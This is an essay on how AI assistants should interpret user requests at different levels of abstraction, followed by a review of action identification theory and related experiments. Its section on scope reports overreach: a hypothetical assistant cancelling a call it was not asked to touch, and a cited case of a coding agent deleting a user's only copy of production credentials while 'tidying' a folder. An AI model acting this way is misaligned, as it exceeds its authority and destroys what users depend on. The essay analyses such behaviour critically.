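# At What Level of Abstraction AI Assistants Should Represent What a User Wants

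## One request, several descriptions of what the user wants

An AI assistant carries out requests made in ordinary language, often with direct access to the user's calendar, mail and files. People seldom spell out everything they want. They name something to do, but they have a reason for it, and usually another reason behind that one. A description's level of abstraction ranges from low, for how someone does something, to high, for why they do it or to what effect. An assistant's designers have to decide which level it should work from, because two descriptions that both fit a request can call for different actions.

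On a Tuesday, a user asks an AI assistant, "Move my 3pm with Dana to Thursday." Dana is a colleague. The user also has a call with a supplier at 4pm and a report due on Wednesday morning. The assistant can edit the calendar and send mail. At least four descriptions of what the user wants fit this request, listed here from least to most abstract.

| What the user wants | Acts the description seems to permit |
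|---|---|
| Edit the calendar entry | Change the date of one entry and leave the hour at 3pm |
| Have the meeting on Thursday at a time that suits both | Check both calendars, choose another hour, write to Dana, send a new invitation |
| Free this afternoon to finish a report | Move or cancel the supplier call, decline new invitations, put Dana's meeting on Friday or drop it |
| Do well at work | Rewrite the report, ask the manager for more time, cancel other meetings all week |

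Descriptions further down the table allow more acts and depend less on the wording of the request. Thursday is essential to the first two descriptions but irrelevant to the third, since a Friday meeting would clear the afternoon just as well. A broad enough description can even permit the opposite of what the user said. An assistant working from "do well at work" could conclude that the user should see Dana today, and leave the meeting where it was.

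### How "by" orders the descriptions

The user finishes the report by freeing the afternoon, and frees the afternoon by moving the meeting. The order can't be reversed, because nobody moves a meeting by freeing the afternoon. Going down the chain, from the report to the meeting, shows how the user does each thing, and going up shows why.

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), gives four descriptions of what one man is doing. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people inside. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* finds the same order by repeatedly asking why he is acting. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping to replenish the water supply.

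Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, used the example of a person who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson both held that someone who does one thing by doing another performs a single act, so alerting the burglar and flipping the switch are the same act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes rival views, including one on which the person performs a chain of actions. The dispute matters little for assistants, because the "by" order is the same on either view.

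The person also alerted the burglar, but didn't want to. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that the consequences of an intentional act supply further descriptions of what the agent did, which philosophers call the accordion effect. Moving Dana's meeting, for example, also frees a meeting room and delays whatever Dana wanted to discuss. An assistant could list every such effect accurately without identifying why the user wanted the meeting moved. Anscombe considered a man who knows about the poison in the water he pumps, but says he was only doing his job. He foresees the poisoning but doesn't give it as his reason for pumping.

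These examples concern acts already under way, where one event can satisfy every description at once. A request comes before the act, when several different acts could meet each description, and an act that fits one row of the table may not fit another. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, observe that a person who acts on their own intention is both its bearer and its executor, whereas with an AI system the user bears the intent and the system executes it. Every design therefore involves some stance on what the user wants, whether or not the designers thought about it.

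Level is always relative to another description of the same action. "Edit the calendar entry" sits at the bottom of the table, yet it is high beside "click the date field and type Thursday". Researchers cut the ladder in different places:

- Ram and colleagues distinguish an end state whose means the system chooses, a concrete operation, and the physical movements or clicks that the system should reproduce.
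- *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) uses four levels. One of them records what an action does in the interface, such as selecting a button and thereby closing a dialog box, without recording why that helped with the task.
- Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, describe eating as chewing, as picking up food, and as an activity with a meaning for the person.

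In all of these schemes, the classification of "have the meeting on Thursday at a time that suits both" depends on what it is compared with, since it is an end state relative to the calendar edit but a means relative to the free afternoon.

A single ladder is a simplification. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems store a worker's goals as a graph, with "why" links running up and "how" links running down. The links come from action identification theory, a psychological account of how people identify their own actions. In such a graph, one activity can serve several goals. For example, the user may be moving the meeting both for the sake of the report and because Dana's figures are not ready.

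### Wording errors and inference errors

An underspecified request leaves open a detail that the assistant must settle in order to act, most obviously the hour on Thursday in this case. Ram and colleagues separate three conditions that look the same from outside. The user may be content with any reasonable hour, may have a particular hour in mind but not have mentioned it, or may have no answer yet but would reject some hours on seeing them. A sensible default is enough in the first case but can fail the user in the other two.

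A **wording error** is doing what a request literally says when that fails the user's purpose. Suppose a user asks the assistant to move Tuesday's three o'clock meeting with Dana to Thursday, but Dana never works on Thursday afternoons. If the assistant changes only the date, the calendar will show a meeting that won't happen. The same edit would be fine if the user cared only about clearing Tuesday. Whether a literal reading is an error therefore depends on the user's purpose, which the assistant can't determine from the wording alone.

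An assistant makes an **inference error** when it acts on a purpose the user does not have. Suppose the user is moving the meeting only because Dana's figures arrive on Wednesday. The assistant finds the report deadline in the calendar, infers that the user wants a clear afternoon, and postpones the supplier call as well. The deadline is real and the inference is plausible, but the user needs to have that call today.

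### Scope and overreach

Suppose instead that the user does want the afternoon for the report. The assistant moves Dana's meeting and cancels the supplier call. It has read the purpose correctly, and the report gets written. But the user never asked it to deal with the call, and might have preferred to have a short call or to apologise to the supplier in person. **Scope** is the set of acts a request authorises, whether stated or understood, and **overreach** is acting outside it, even when the act serves the user's real purpose.

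Two papers on coding agents (assistants that edit files and run commands on a developer's machine) formally define the problem, and neither definition mentions misunderstanding. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an operation overeager when it lies outside the set of actions that the prompt authorises "explicitly or implicitly" and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place. *SNARE* (2026) gives a shorter definition, in which the agent completes the stated task and also performs unauthorised actions.

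Qu and colleagues give the example of a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is the only surviving copy of some production passwords and keys. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. It may have misread "tidy", which would make this partly an inference error. The supplier call is a clearer example because the purpose there is not in doubt.

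Lawyers have worked on scope for much longer, because people have long acted on behalf of others. Agency law calls the person who gives instructions the principal and the person who acts the agent. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, reproduces the American rule that an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, together with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver sent across the country with a package may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply the rule to a document that has to go by overnight mail. If the principal names no carrier, the agent may pick one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may owe the difference.

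The rule handles the second row of the table well, because writing to Dana about a new hour is incidental to moving the meeting. It helps less with the supplier call, which is necessary for freeing the afternoon but not for moving the meeting. "Objectives" can be described at any level, so the legal test can't settle the case until someone chooses a level. In the casebook's extreme example, a person told to fix the brakes opens a laboratory to develop new braking technology, which serves the principal's objective if that objective is described broadly as better brakes.

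In one of its exercises, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques. One cheque comes with printed terms on the back, under which endorsing it also gives up all the photographer's legal claims against the payer. The manager believes she is authorised only to endorse and deposit cheques. Permission for an act under one description does not settle whether it is permitted under another. An assistant faces the same problem when, for example, moving a meeting also means losing the deposit on a room.

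The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also lists two separate duties: to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and to act only within the scope of actual authority. An agent who exceeds that authority is in breach even if they meant to help the principal. The enforcement of these duties does not carry over to AI assistants. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties when they misbehave, and software does not.

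### Predictability

**Predictability** is how well the user can forecast what the assistant will do with a request. Suppose the assistant moves the meeting to 8.30 on Thursday morning, the only hour free in both calendars. It has understood the purpose and stayed within scope, but the user expected three o'clock and doesn't learn the new time until nine on Thursday, half an hour after the meeting was due to start.

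Research on robot planning has a similar measure. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores the opening steps of a plan by how many ways of finishing it remain in the observer's mental model, with fewer ways meaning more predictable behaviour. For an assistant, the request takes the place of those opening steps. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) separates predictable behaviour from legible behaviour, which reveals the agent's goal. *Explicability?* (2018) notes that an observer may forecast a plan correctly while being wrong about its goal.

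An assistant that understands its user better can be harder for that user to predict. A program that only ever changes the date field is easy to predict, but it will book Dana for an afternoon when Dana is not at work. An assistant that weighs deadlines, calendars and past habits may choose better, but its choice depends on facts the user has forgotten or never saw.

### What the assistant represents, may do and tells the user

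Arguments about whether assistants should follow the letter or the purpose of a request often conflate three questions: which descriptions of the user's aim the assistant represents and draws on, which acts it may take, and what it tells the user. The answers can be at different levels of abstraction. An assistant could represent the user's aims for the report and the free afternoon, be allowed only to reschedule Dana, and tell the user, "Moved to Thursday at 11. You still have the supplier at four; shall I move that too?"

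In that reply, the higher description is useful but doesn't authorise anything. This is compatible with Qu and colleagues' definition of overeager behaviour, which excludes intentions that the agent never carries out. Molinaro and colleagues want systems to represent far more of people's goals than they do now, but hold that a goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically get the same standing as one the person has endorsed. Inferring a goal can also require permission. An assistant might search private mail to find out why the user wants Thursday, and under Qu and colleagues' definition, looking in a sensitive place without authorisation counts as overeager even if nothing changes.

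Molinaro and colleagues recommend that systems keep an interpretation visible and open to correction when it materially changes the scope of a response, and that they ask the user when plausible readings lead to substantially different actions. But Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the systems rarely present intent as something the user can inspect and revise, and almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm intention. Showing more may also be disruptive. Jung and colleagues suggest, based on a conceptual model they have not tested, that raising a long-term goal while someone is busy with a simple task may feel this way. For example, a user who wants to move a meeting may not welcome a remark about their career.

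The question is at what level of abstraction an assistant should represent what a user wants, and how far that level should determine what the assistant may do and what it reports to the user. Psychologists have studied how people identify their own actions and when they shift from one level to another, but the people in their experiments act on their own purposes. Applying the findings to an assistant that acts for someone else requires a separate argument. More direct evidence comes from developers' rules for their models, controlled tests in which agents receive incomplete requests, records of real working sessions, and studies of what users expect, approve of and notice.

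## The theory of how people identify their own actions

People who move a meeting in their calendar can describe the act to themselves in several ways, from "clicking on the date" to "freeing the afternoon". Two American social psychologists, Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner, developed action identification theory to explain which description a person has in mind at a given moment and what makes it change. *What Do People Think They're Doing?*, published in *Psychological Review* in 1987, sets out the theory. Vallacher and Wegner call each such description an **act identity**. The **prepotent identity** is the one the person has in mind while acting and uses to guide and check the action.

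### The three principles

1. People carry out an action under its prepotent identity.
2. When a lower and a higher identity are both available, the higher one tends to become prepotent.
3. When people can't keep an action going under its prepotent identity, a lower one tends to become prepotent.

Suppose a visitor presses a doorbell and nobody comes. If the visitor's prepotent identity is "pushing a doorbell", the action succeeded and is over. If it is "seeing if someone is home", the visitor still doesn't know, because the bell may be broken, and will probably knock or look through a window. The physical movement is the same under both identities, but they differ in what counts as success, and so in what the visitor does next.

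People tend to move toward higher-level identities because they want to understand what they are doing. *The Presentation of Self Through Action Identification* (Vallacher, Wegner and Frederick, 1987) describes the prepotent identity as a trade-off between that wish and the demands of performance. "Throwing a party" makes better sense of a host's evening than "preparing appetizers" does, because it covers the appetizers, the cocktails and everything else. But it is a poor guide to what to do in the kitchen. To throw the party, the host has to think for a while about appetizers, or perhaps only about boiling shrimp.

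People therefore prefer to identify their actions at a higher level and move to a lower one only when they have to, which makes low identities unstable. Once the shrimp are cooked, the host has no reason to keep thinking about them and goes back to thinking about the party.

### How people settle on a level

A learner driver sets off thinking about driving to the shops. The car stalls, so the learner thinks about changing gear. It stalls again, and the learner thinks only about letting the clutch up slowly, which works. After a few days the learner can work the clutch without thinking about it and thinks about changing gear instead, then about turning out of the street, and after some months about driving to the shops again. A steep hill or an unfamiliar hire car can bring the clutch back to mind for a minute or two.

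*Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* (Watkins, 2011) describes the process as an oscillation in which people move up and down between levels over repeated attempts until they settle on the one at which they perform best. This is roughly the highest level at which they can still perform the action, and it rises with practice.

When people move from a low-level identity for an action back to a higher-level one, it may not be the one they started with. Someone might take up the piano to impress friends, spend two years on scales and fingering, and then find that they play to relax. Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) call this emergence in *The Emergence of Action*. People discover that they are doing something they did not set out to do, and then carry on with the action as they now understand it.

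Emergence is more likely when people think of their actions at a low level. Suppose a man is helping a neighbour move house, and a passer-by remarks that the neighbour is taking advantage of him. If he thinks of himself as helping a friend, he already has a satisfying account of what he is doing and will probably dismiss the remark. If for the last half hour he has thought only about getting a sofa round a corner, he has no such account, so he may accept the remark and even go home. According to the theory, people tend to focus on the details of an action before they adopt a new purpose for it.

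The principles predict whether a person will move to a higher or lower level, but not which higher identity they will reach. Someone "playing scales" could come to see the action as "impressing my friends" or as "relaxing", which are both higher-level identities. Predicting which one would require knowing what the situation suggests and what the person already cares about.

### Context, difficulty and experience

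Vallacher and Wegner name three determinants of the level at which people identify an action. One is context, the main source of higher identities. Adding up a column of figures may be "doing my taxes" at home and "showing that I can do arithmetic" in an examination room. Context can also lower the level when it disrupts the action, as when "making breakfast" becomes "finding a pan" in an unfamiliar kitchen.

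The difficulty of an action limits how abstractly a person can identify it and still perform it. Practice raises the limit by joining the parts of the action into larger units, so the parts no longer need separate attention. A typist first identifies the action as striking keys, then as typing words, and later as writing a letter. The lower-level identities remain available, and the typist returns to them when a key sticks.

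The theory risks being circular. If the only sign that an action was hard is that the person's level dropped, then the claim that hard actions lower the level can never turn out false. The theory needs a measure of how hard an action is to keep going that doesn't depend on how people identify it. Vallacher and Wegner use five such measures, which they call maintenance indicators. The table applies them to two household jobs.

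| Maintenance indicator | Locking one's own front door | Assembling a wardrobe for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easy | Hard |
| Familiarity | Daily routine | New |
| Complexity | One way to do it | Many steps, and many ways to go about them |
| Enactment time | Seconds | An afternoon |
| Learning time | A minute | Several wardrobes |
| Likely prepotent identity | "Securing the house" | "Fitting this peg into that panel" |

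Most of these ratings depend on the person as well as the action. A furniture fitter who has built hundreds of wardrobes may well think of the job as "finishing the bedroom".

### Stable aims and flexible means

People who control an action at a high level can change the means while keeping the same aim. For example, when a cyclist's chain breaks, a cyclist whose prepotent identity for the action is "getting exercise" can go jogging instead, because jogging is exercise too. If the prepotent identity is "riding a bicycle", the cyclist has no reason to jog and will try to mend the chain.

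Watkins gives the similar case of someone stuck on a poem. If they think of their goal as being creative, they can play music instead. A higher identity can also settle a conflict between two lower goals. For example, a person who wants always to tell the truth and never to upset anyone will sometimes be unable to do both. Both goals may serve a wish to be considerate, and someone who thinks at that level can decide which matters more today or find another way to be considerate.

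The drawback of this flexibility is that a higher identity leaves things out. Someone who planned to post a letter on a bike ride may forget it if they think of the ride as "getting exercise" and jog a different route instead. According to Watkins, thinking at an abstract level makes people less distractible and less impulsive, but also less responsive to changes in the situation, and it gives them less specific guidance on what to do.

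Under low-level control, by contrast, the identity specifies the means, so the person has little room to substitute one act for another. The aim is also easier to change, as it was for the man with the sofa, who changed his plans after one remark, because someone thinking only about movements has no purpose in mind to weigh against a new account of what the movements are for.

Higher identities also reveal more about the person. We learn very little about someone from hearing that they jumped into the water, as Vallacher and colleagues point out, but hearing that they were saving a drowning person suggests courage and concern for human life. People can take advantage of this when they describe their actions to others. "I fixed the wiring in the house" sounds more competent than "I operated a screwdriver", though a modest person may prefer the second description, and someone whose repair failed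 can't honestly give the first. The level at which people describe an action to others is thus imperfect evidence of the identity they had in mind while doing it.

### Control at the wrong level

Vallacher and Wegner argue that circumstances can keep people above or below the right level for identifying an action. The theory explains poor performance mainly by this mismatch.

People who think of an action at too high a level know what they want but not what to do next. A learner driver who keeps thinking about getting to the shops will keep stalling, because that doesn't help them judge when to let up the clutch. Thinking at too low a level disrupts a practised skill. A skilled typist who starts to attend to each finger has to control separately movements that used to run together, and will slow down and make mistakes. The theory predicts that the best level depends on the person's skill,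 so the same advice to concentrate on the details should help the learner and hurt the expert.

Prizes, rivals and audiences all bring the consequences of an action to mind, so they tend to keep people identifying it at a high level. This pressure should do little harm when the action is easy, and it may help. It should do more harm when the action is hard, because the person needs to attend to the details and thinking about the prize gets in the way. Instructions can cause the opposite problem by drawing attention to details the person doesn't need to think about, for example when a coach asks an experienced golfer to watch their wrists.

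According to Watkins, people can also fail at an abstract goal because their concrete steps don't serve it or because they don't know the procedure in enough detail. Watkins proposes that an inability to shift between levels of abstraction as circumstances change contributes to several psychological disorders, and reviews evidence that people with depression tend to think about negative events too abstractly. Asking why they always fail, for instance, gives them little help in deciding what to do next.

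### Roots in philosophy and control theory

The idea that one action has many descriptions came from philosophy. Vallacher and colleagues credit Arthur Danto, Alvin Goldman and Anscombe, whose man at the pump was both moving his arm and poisoning a household. Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) analysed in detail how a person does one thing by doing another. Unlike Anscombe, Goldman counted flipping a switch and turning on a light as two acts, the first of which generates the second. Vallacher and Wegner needed only the order of the descriptions, from what a person does to what they do by doing it. They replaced Anscombe's question of which descriptions an act is intentional under with a psychological one, about which description is guiding the person now and what would replace it.

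The idea that a description can guide behaviour has a precedent in control theory. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. William T. Powers (1973) argued that people work in a similar way, in his phrase, "behavior is the control of perception". A driver in a crosswind constantly moves the wheel, in no fixed pattern, so that the car stays in the middle of its lane in the driver's view.

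Powers arranged control systems in layers. *The Control of Perception* describes five orders of them from the bottom up, with the control of transitions fourth and the control of sequences fifth, before it turns to higher levels. A system in an upper layer sets the target for the layer below, which sets the target for the next, and so on down to the muscles. The upper target can stay the same while the lower ones change with conditions, which gives a mechanism for stable aims and flexible means.

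Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, two American psychologists, brought the hierarchy into the study of personality and motivation. In the version Watkins describes, the top level holds a person's sense of their ideal self. The next level holds principles, such as being honest, and the level below that holds the actions that carry out a principle, such as telling a friend the truth. The lower levels change faster. For example, a driver tenses many muscles to make one turn and makes many turns to reach a friend's house.

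This picture differs from Vallacher and Wegner's in one respect. They hold that a person acts under a single prepotent identity, whereas the layers in Powers's model all operate at once (Powers, 2011, *Perceptual Control Theory*). Carver and Scheier reconcile the two by proposing that the highest level in control at any moment is the one the person is attending to. The levels below it keep working without attention, and the levels above it may be inactive, so people can spend a whole morning on errands without thinking about their ideals.

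Some control theorists reject this use of the model. Mary Powers (1994) complained that psychologists from Carver and Scheier onwards had distorted key concepts of William Powers's theory and added elements inconsistent with it. The principles of action identification theory can be tested without any particular model of the layers beneath them, so her objection doesn't count against the theory itself. It does mean that experimental support for Powers's original model would not automatically support the psychologists' versions.

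### Construal level theory

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *Temporal Construal* (2003) gives a different explanation of why people change level. It proposes that people think about events in the distant future more abstractly than about events in the near future. "Construal" is their word for how a person mentally represents something. For example, a person might think of reading a science fiction book next year as "broadening my horizons" and of reading one tomorrow as "flipping pages". Their *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) extends the claim beyond time to distance in space, distance between oneself and other people, and distance between what is real or likely and what is hypothetical or unlikely.

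Trope and Liberman argue that people think about distant events abstractly because abstract descriptions are more likely to stay accurate as distance increases. A person who plans to contact a friend next month can be fairly sure that the plan will still make sense then. A plan to email the friend is more likely to fail, because there may be no internet connection. For distant events, it therefore makes sense to think about the goal and leave the method until later. They add that people overgeneralise this habit and think abstractly about distant events even when they know all the details and the details won't change. They also claim that thinking about something abstractly makes it seem further away.

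Their notion of level is broader than Vallacher and Wegner's because it covers the difference between central and incidental features as well as the difference between why and how. Replacing the speaker changes a guest lecture more than changing the room does, so the speaker is a higher-level feature. The topic is also higher-level than the room, because it matters wherever the lecture is held, while the room matters only if the topic is interesting. Action identification theory has no ranking for the speaker and the room, because a person doesn't do one by doing the other.

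The theory also applies to how people choose actions. Trope and Liberman link the "why" of an action to its desirability and the "how" to its feasibility, and they predict that people will choose distant activities for how attractive they are and near ones for how easy they are. Someone who agrees in spring to give a talk in autumn may be thinking about the subject, and may not think about the evenings of preparation until the last week. On this view, people may know how much work is involved but give it too little weight.

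The two theories often make the same prediction. Under both, people should think about the details of a difficult action that is about to happen, but not those of an easy one a year away. The theories differ on easy actions in the near future. Under action identification theory, a person about to watch television should still think of its purpose because the action is easy, whereas under construal level theory they should think more about the details because the action is near. Trope and Liberman report that participants in a 1998 study tended to redescribe watching television in the near future as "flipping channels", and argue that difficulty can't be the reason, since flipping channels isn't hard.

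Construal level theory also covers events that people don't bring about, such as the outcome of a lottery, whereas Vallacher and Wegner's principles apply only to actions. But action identification theory covers differences that distance can't explain. A beginner and a concert pianist who are about to play the same piano are equally close to the action, yet Vallacher and Wegner would expect the beginner to think about fingers and the pianist about the music.

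The effects of distance and difficulty are hard to separate in an experiment, because distance can make a task feel less difficult, as Thomas and Tsai (2012) found in *Psychological Distance and Subjective Experience*. An experimenter who moves an event further away may therefore also make it feel easier, and either change could raise the level at which people identify it. The television example avoids this problem, because watching television feels easy at any distance. But the participants were imagining and describing activities rather than doing them, and Vallacher and Wegner's principles are primarily about what guides people while they act.

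In another part of the 1998 study, participants chose between a "why" phrase and a "how" phrase for everyday activities such as locking a door. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated that part in many laboratories and found a far smaller effect of distance than the original study did. This weakens the evidence that easy actions change level as they get closer, and so weakens Trope and Liberman's case for distance as a separate cause. It does not show that Vallacher and Wegner were right about difficulty, because the laboratories varied only distance.

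## Experiments on when people change level

Calderon and colleagues tested only the effect of distance. In the 1980s, Vallacher, Wegner and their students tested action identification theory's own predictions about difficulty, new purposes and performance, mostly on American undergraduates.

The experimenters could not observe a prepotent identity directly, so they asked participants about it. In some studies, participants did something and then rated how well each identity on a list described what they had done. In others, they read the name of an action and picked one of two descriptions of it. For "locking a door", the options are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house", and a person's score is the number of higher-level options picked. In the rating studies, an identity can fit an action in hindsight without having guided it. In the studies with paired descriptions, participants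 are usually not performing the action when they choose.

### Harder actions and lower identities

Wegner and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by making a familiar action awkward. They gave 32 students coffee, either in an ordinary cup or in one fixed to the top of a tin can full of rocks. The awkward cup stood about 20 centimetres high and weighed half a kilogram. The students then rated different identities, or descriptions, of what they had done. Seven low-level identities, such as "swallowing", received 55 percent of the total ratings from students with the awkward cup and 43 percent from the others. "Promoting my caffeine habit" and "getting nervous" received a smaller share from students with the awkward cup.

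Vallacher and Wegner's 1987 paper describes a similar study with Cheetos, a cheese-flavoured corn snack. Participants who ate them with chopsticks identified the action at a lower level than participants who used their hands.

Both results fit the theory, but they also have a more ordinary explanation. Someone who has just lifted a half-kilogram cup to their mouth has good reason to agree that they were lifting a cup, whatever they had in mind at the time. The ratings show that low-level descriptions had become more apt, but don't establish that those descriptions were guiding the action.

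The 1987 paper also compares different actions. 274 students chose between a lower and a higher identity for each of 25 everyday actions, and 50 other students rated the same actions on the maintenance indicators, such as difficulty and familiarity. Using separate groups deals with the worry about circularity, because nobody's choice of identity could influence their rating of difficulty. The students chose the higher identity 66 percent of the time on average, and less often for harder actions. How often they chose it correlated −.48 with rated difficulty and −.39 with an index that combined the indicators.

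The sample size for these correlations is 25, the number of actions, not 274. With 25 cases, a correlation must reach about .40 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level on a two-sided test. The correlation for difficulty is significant (p is about .015), and the one for the combined index falls just short (p is about .054). The index is significant on a one-sided test, which is defensible when a theory predicts the direction in advance. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for difficulty runs from about −.10 to −.74, so the relationship could be slight or strong.

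The figure of 66 percent may overstate the support for the second principle, that people prefer higher identities, because the higher options also tend to sound nicer. When Calderon and colleagues asked 302 people to compare the paired options on the Behavior Identification Form, the standard questionnaire of this kind, participants rated the abstract options as more positive by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Some students may have picked "securing the house" because it sounded nicer. The preference also varies from sample to sample. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021), students who were thinking about the next day picked the higher option on the 25-item form only half of the time.

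Practice should have the opposite effect to difficulty. Vallacher and Wegner asked 116 people how much experience they had with five skills and how they identified each one. For all five, people with more experience relied less on low-level identities, and the correlation was significant for three. The study did not assign anyone to practise, so experience may have raised people's level, or people who already saw a larger point in the activity may have been more likely to keep it up.

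An experiment by Dewitte and Lens (1999), in *Determinants of the Action Identification Level and its Influence on Self-Control*, avoids that problem. They gave 475 first-year students a word association task and manipulated how competent the students felt at it. Under the third principle, students who felt incompetent should have moved down to the details. Some did, but others moved up to the question of why they were doing the task at all. Students who felt competent settled in between, on the task as the instructions defined it. Students at this intermediate level persisted longer when the task was unattractive. People who are struggling may either look for a way to continue or start to wonder whether they should, and the theory predicts only the first.

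A person can also have trouble with either the movements an action requires or the plan for it, and a rule that harder actions get lower identities does not distinguish between them. In *What am I doing?*, Potts and Carlson (2022) had participants memorise sequences of letters and enter them by moving a cursor to targets, in a task modelled on typing. Small targets made the aiming harder, and sequences that kept changing made the remembering harder. Both kinds of difficulty affected the level at which people identified the task and how far they felt in control of it, and the two interacted in their effects on performance. Some of the results differed from those of earlier studies.

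### Taking up a new purpose

According to the theory, people absorbed in details are open to a new account of what they are doing. Wegner, Vallacher and Kelly found a pattern consistent with this in telephone interviews about getting married. A month before their wedding, people tended to describe getting married as "expressing my love". The day before, they described it as hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit. A month afterwards, they were more likely than before to endorse "getting problems". The descriptions moved from a high level to a low level and then to a different high-level description, as the theory predicts. But the study was observational, and the newly married people may have endorsed "getting problems" simply because they had problems.

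Wegner and colleagues then tried to produce the effect in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 61 students listed things they did as part of going to college, such as taking notes, or things they did as a result of going, such as improving their job prospects. The students then read an invented newspaper article. In one version, a researcher had found that college graduates have more sex and enjoy it more than other people. In the other, the researcher had found the reverse. The students then rated their agreement with three statements about the article, which gave a belief score from 3 to 21.

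Thinking about details made students less sceptical of the article. Those who had listed details had average belief scores of 11.9 for the cheerful version and 11.4 for the gloomy one, against 10.9 and 8.3 for those who had listed consequences. The difference between the two kinds of list was significant (p < .05). A neutral score would have been 12, so even the students who had listed details were not convinced on average.

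The experimenters saw another possible explanation. Students who had just written down their reasons for going to college might have felt committed to those reasons, and so have resisted a new one. The second experiment therefore asked for no lists. It used the two kinds of coffee cup, with 40 students who drank coffee every day, and went as follows:

1. Each student drank a cup of coffee, which was in fact decaffeinated, while the experimenter set up equipment that supposedly measured physical reactions.
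2. The student filled in a questionnaire with a built-in bias. One version asked how certain they were that coffee made them seek stimulation in 17 different ways, including a liking for "loud, exciting music". The other asked the same about avoiding stimulation, and mentioned soft music.
3. The student listened to music on headphones for eight minutes and adjusted the volume to a comfortable level, while the experimenter secretly recorded the settings.

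The average settings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Cup | Questionnaire suggested seeking stimulation | Questionnaire suggested avoiding stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| Awkward | 5.47 | 4.03 |

Students with the awkward cup turned the music up or down as the questionnaire had suggested (cup × questionnaire interaction, p < .01). This result stands out in the early work because it concerns what people did, not only how they described it.

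The result is also fragile. The four groups contained between 8 and 13 people each. Students with ordinary cups leaned away from the suggestion, which the theory does not explain. That difference was not significant by itself, but it adds to the interaction. The students also hardly endorsed the suggestion in words. On the item about music, those with the awkward cup gave an average certainty of 2.43 out of 5, against 1.74 for those with ordinary cups, and the difference was not significant. If the new identity caused the change in volume, the change in identity should have been at least as easy to detect.

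Wegner and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest for familiar actions. Beginners already think about details, and they can't hold on to a new high-level identity for long because they soon need the details again. The experimenters also suggested applying the effect to heavy smokers. Telling them that they are killing themselves seldom works, perhaps because they already have a satisfying account of what smoking is for. Drawing their attention to the mechanics of smoking first might weaken that account. The two experiments did not test this approach or show how long a suggested purpose lasts. How long it lasts would matter for software too, since a user busy with details might adopt a purpose that an assistant suggests.

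### Performance at different levels

The early evidence about performance was correlational. In a 1982 study, students described what they were doing in the middle of a difficult exam. Those who gave low-level descriptions, such as "reading questions", tended to do better than those who gave only higher-level ones, such as "earning a grade". But doing badly on an exam may cause a student to start thinking about the grade.

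In *That's Easy For You to Say*, Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) randomly assigned people to levels. Fifty-two students, 45 of them women, read a prepared speech to a video camera, arguing for tougher penalties for cheating. The experimenters falsely told them that students would watch the recording. They told half of the speakers that these viewers supported tougher penalties, and the other half that the viewers opposed them.

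A small red light on the camera supposedly blinked when the speaker's voice was too weak. The experimenters told half of each group to expect the light to blink and to keep their voice in mind, and for these speakers it blinked ten times. They told the other half that the light would probably stay off and to concentrate on being persuasive. Raters who did not know the hypothesis counted stammers, ums and long silences. The speakers rated themselves on the other three measures in the table, on scales from 1 to 7. Lower numbers are better on every measure.

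| Measure | Easy audience, think about persuading | Easy audience, think about voice | Hard audience, think about persuading | Hard audience, think about voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech errors | 6.85 | 11.31 | 10.85 | 8.15 |
| Anxiety | 3.76 | 5.20 | 5.42 | 3.71 |
| Sense of having failed to persuade | 3.85 | 5.19 | 5.10 | 4.35 |
| Dissatisfaction with delivery | 3.85 | 5.54 | 4.95 | 4.44 |

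The results follow the pattern the theory predicts, and the interaction between audience and instruction was significant on all four measures. With an easy audience, thinking about the voice made every measure significantly worse. With a hard audience, it clearly reduced anxiety, but the reduction in speech errors could easily be chance (p < .19), and the other two differences were not significant either. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that attention to detail harms an easy performance than that it helps a difficult one.

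"Hard" also had an unusual meaning here. Every speaker read the same words aloud. The viewers' supposed opinions changed how likely the speaker was to persuade them, and probably how much the speaker worried, but didn't make the words harder to pronounce. A learner driver's difficulty with the clutch is different, because the action itself is hard to perform.

Vallacher and colleagues considered several rival explanations. If the light was just a distraction, it should have hurt everyone. If it gave nervous speakers something to blame for their nerves, or an excuse in case they did badly, it should have helped speakers with a hard audience but not harmed those with an easy one. No single explanation fits the whole pattern, but two together might, since the light could have distracted calm speakers and reassured nervous ones. The experiment doesn't rule that out, and it had no group that received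 neither instruction.

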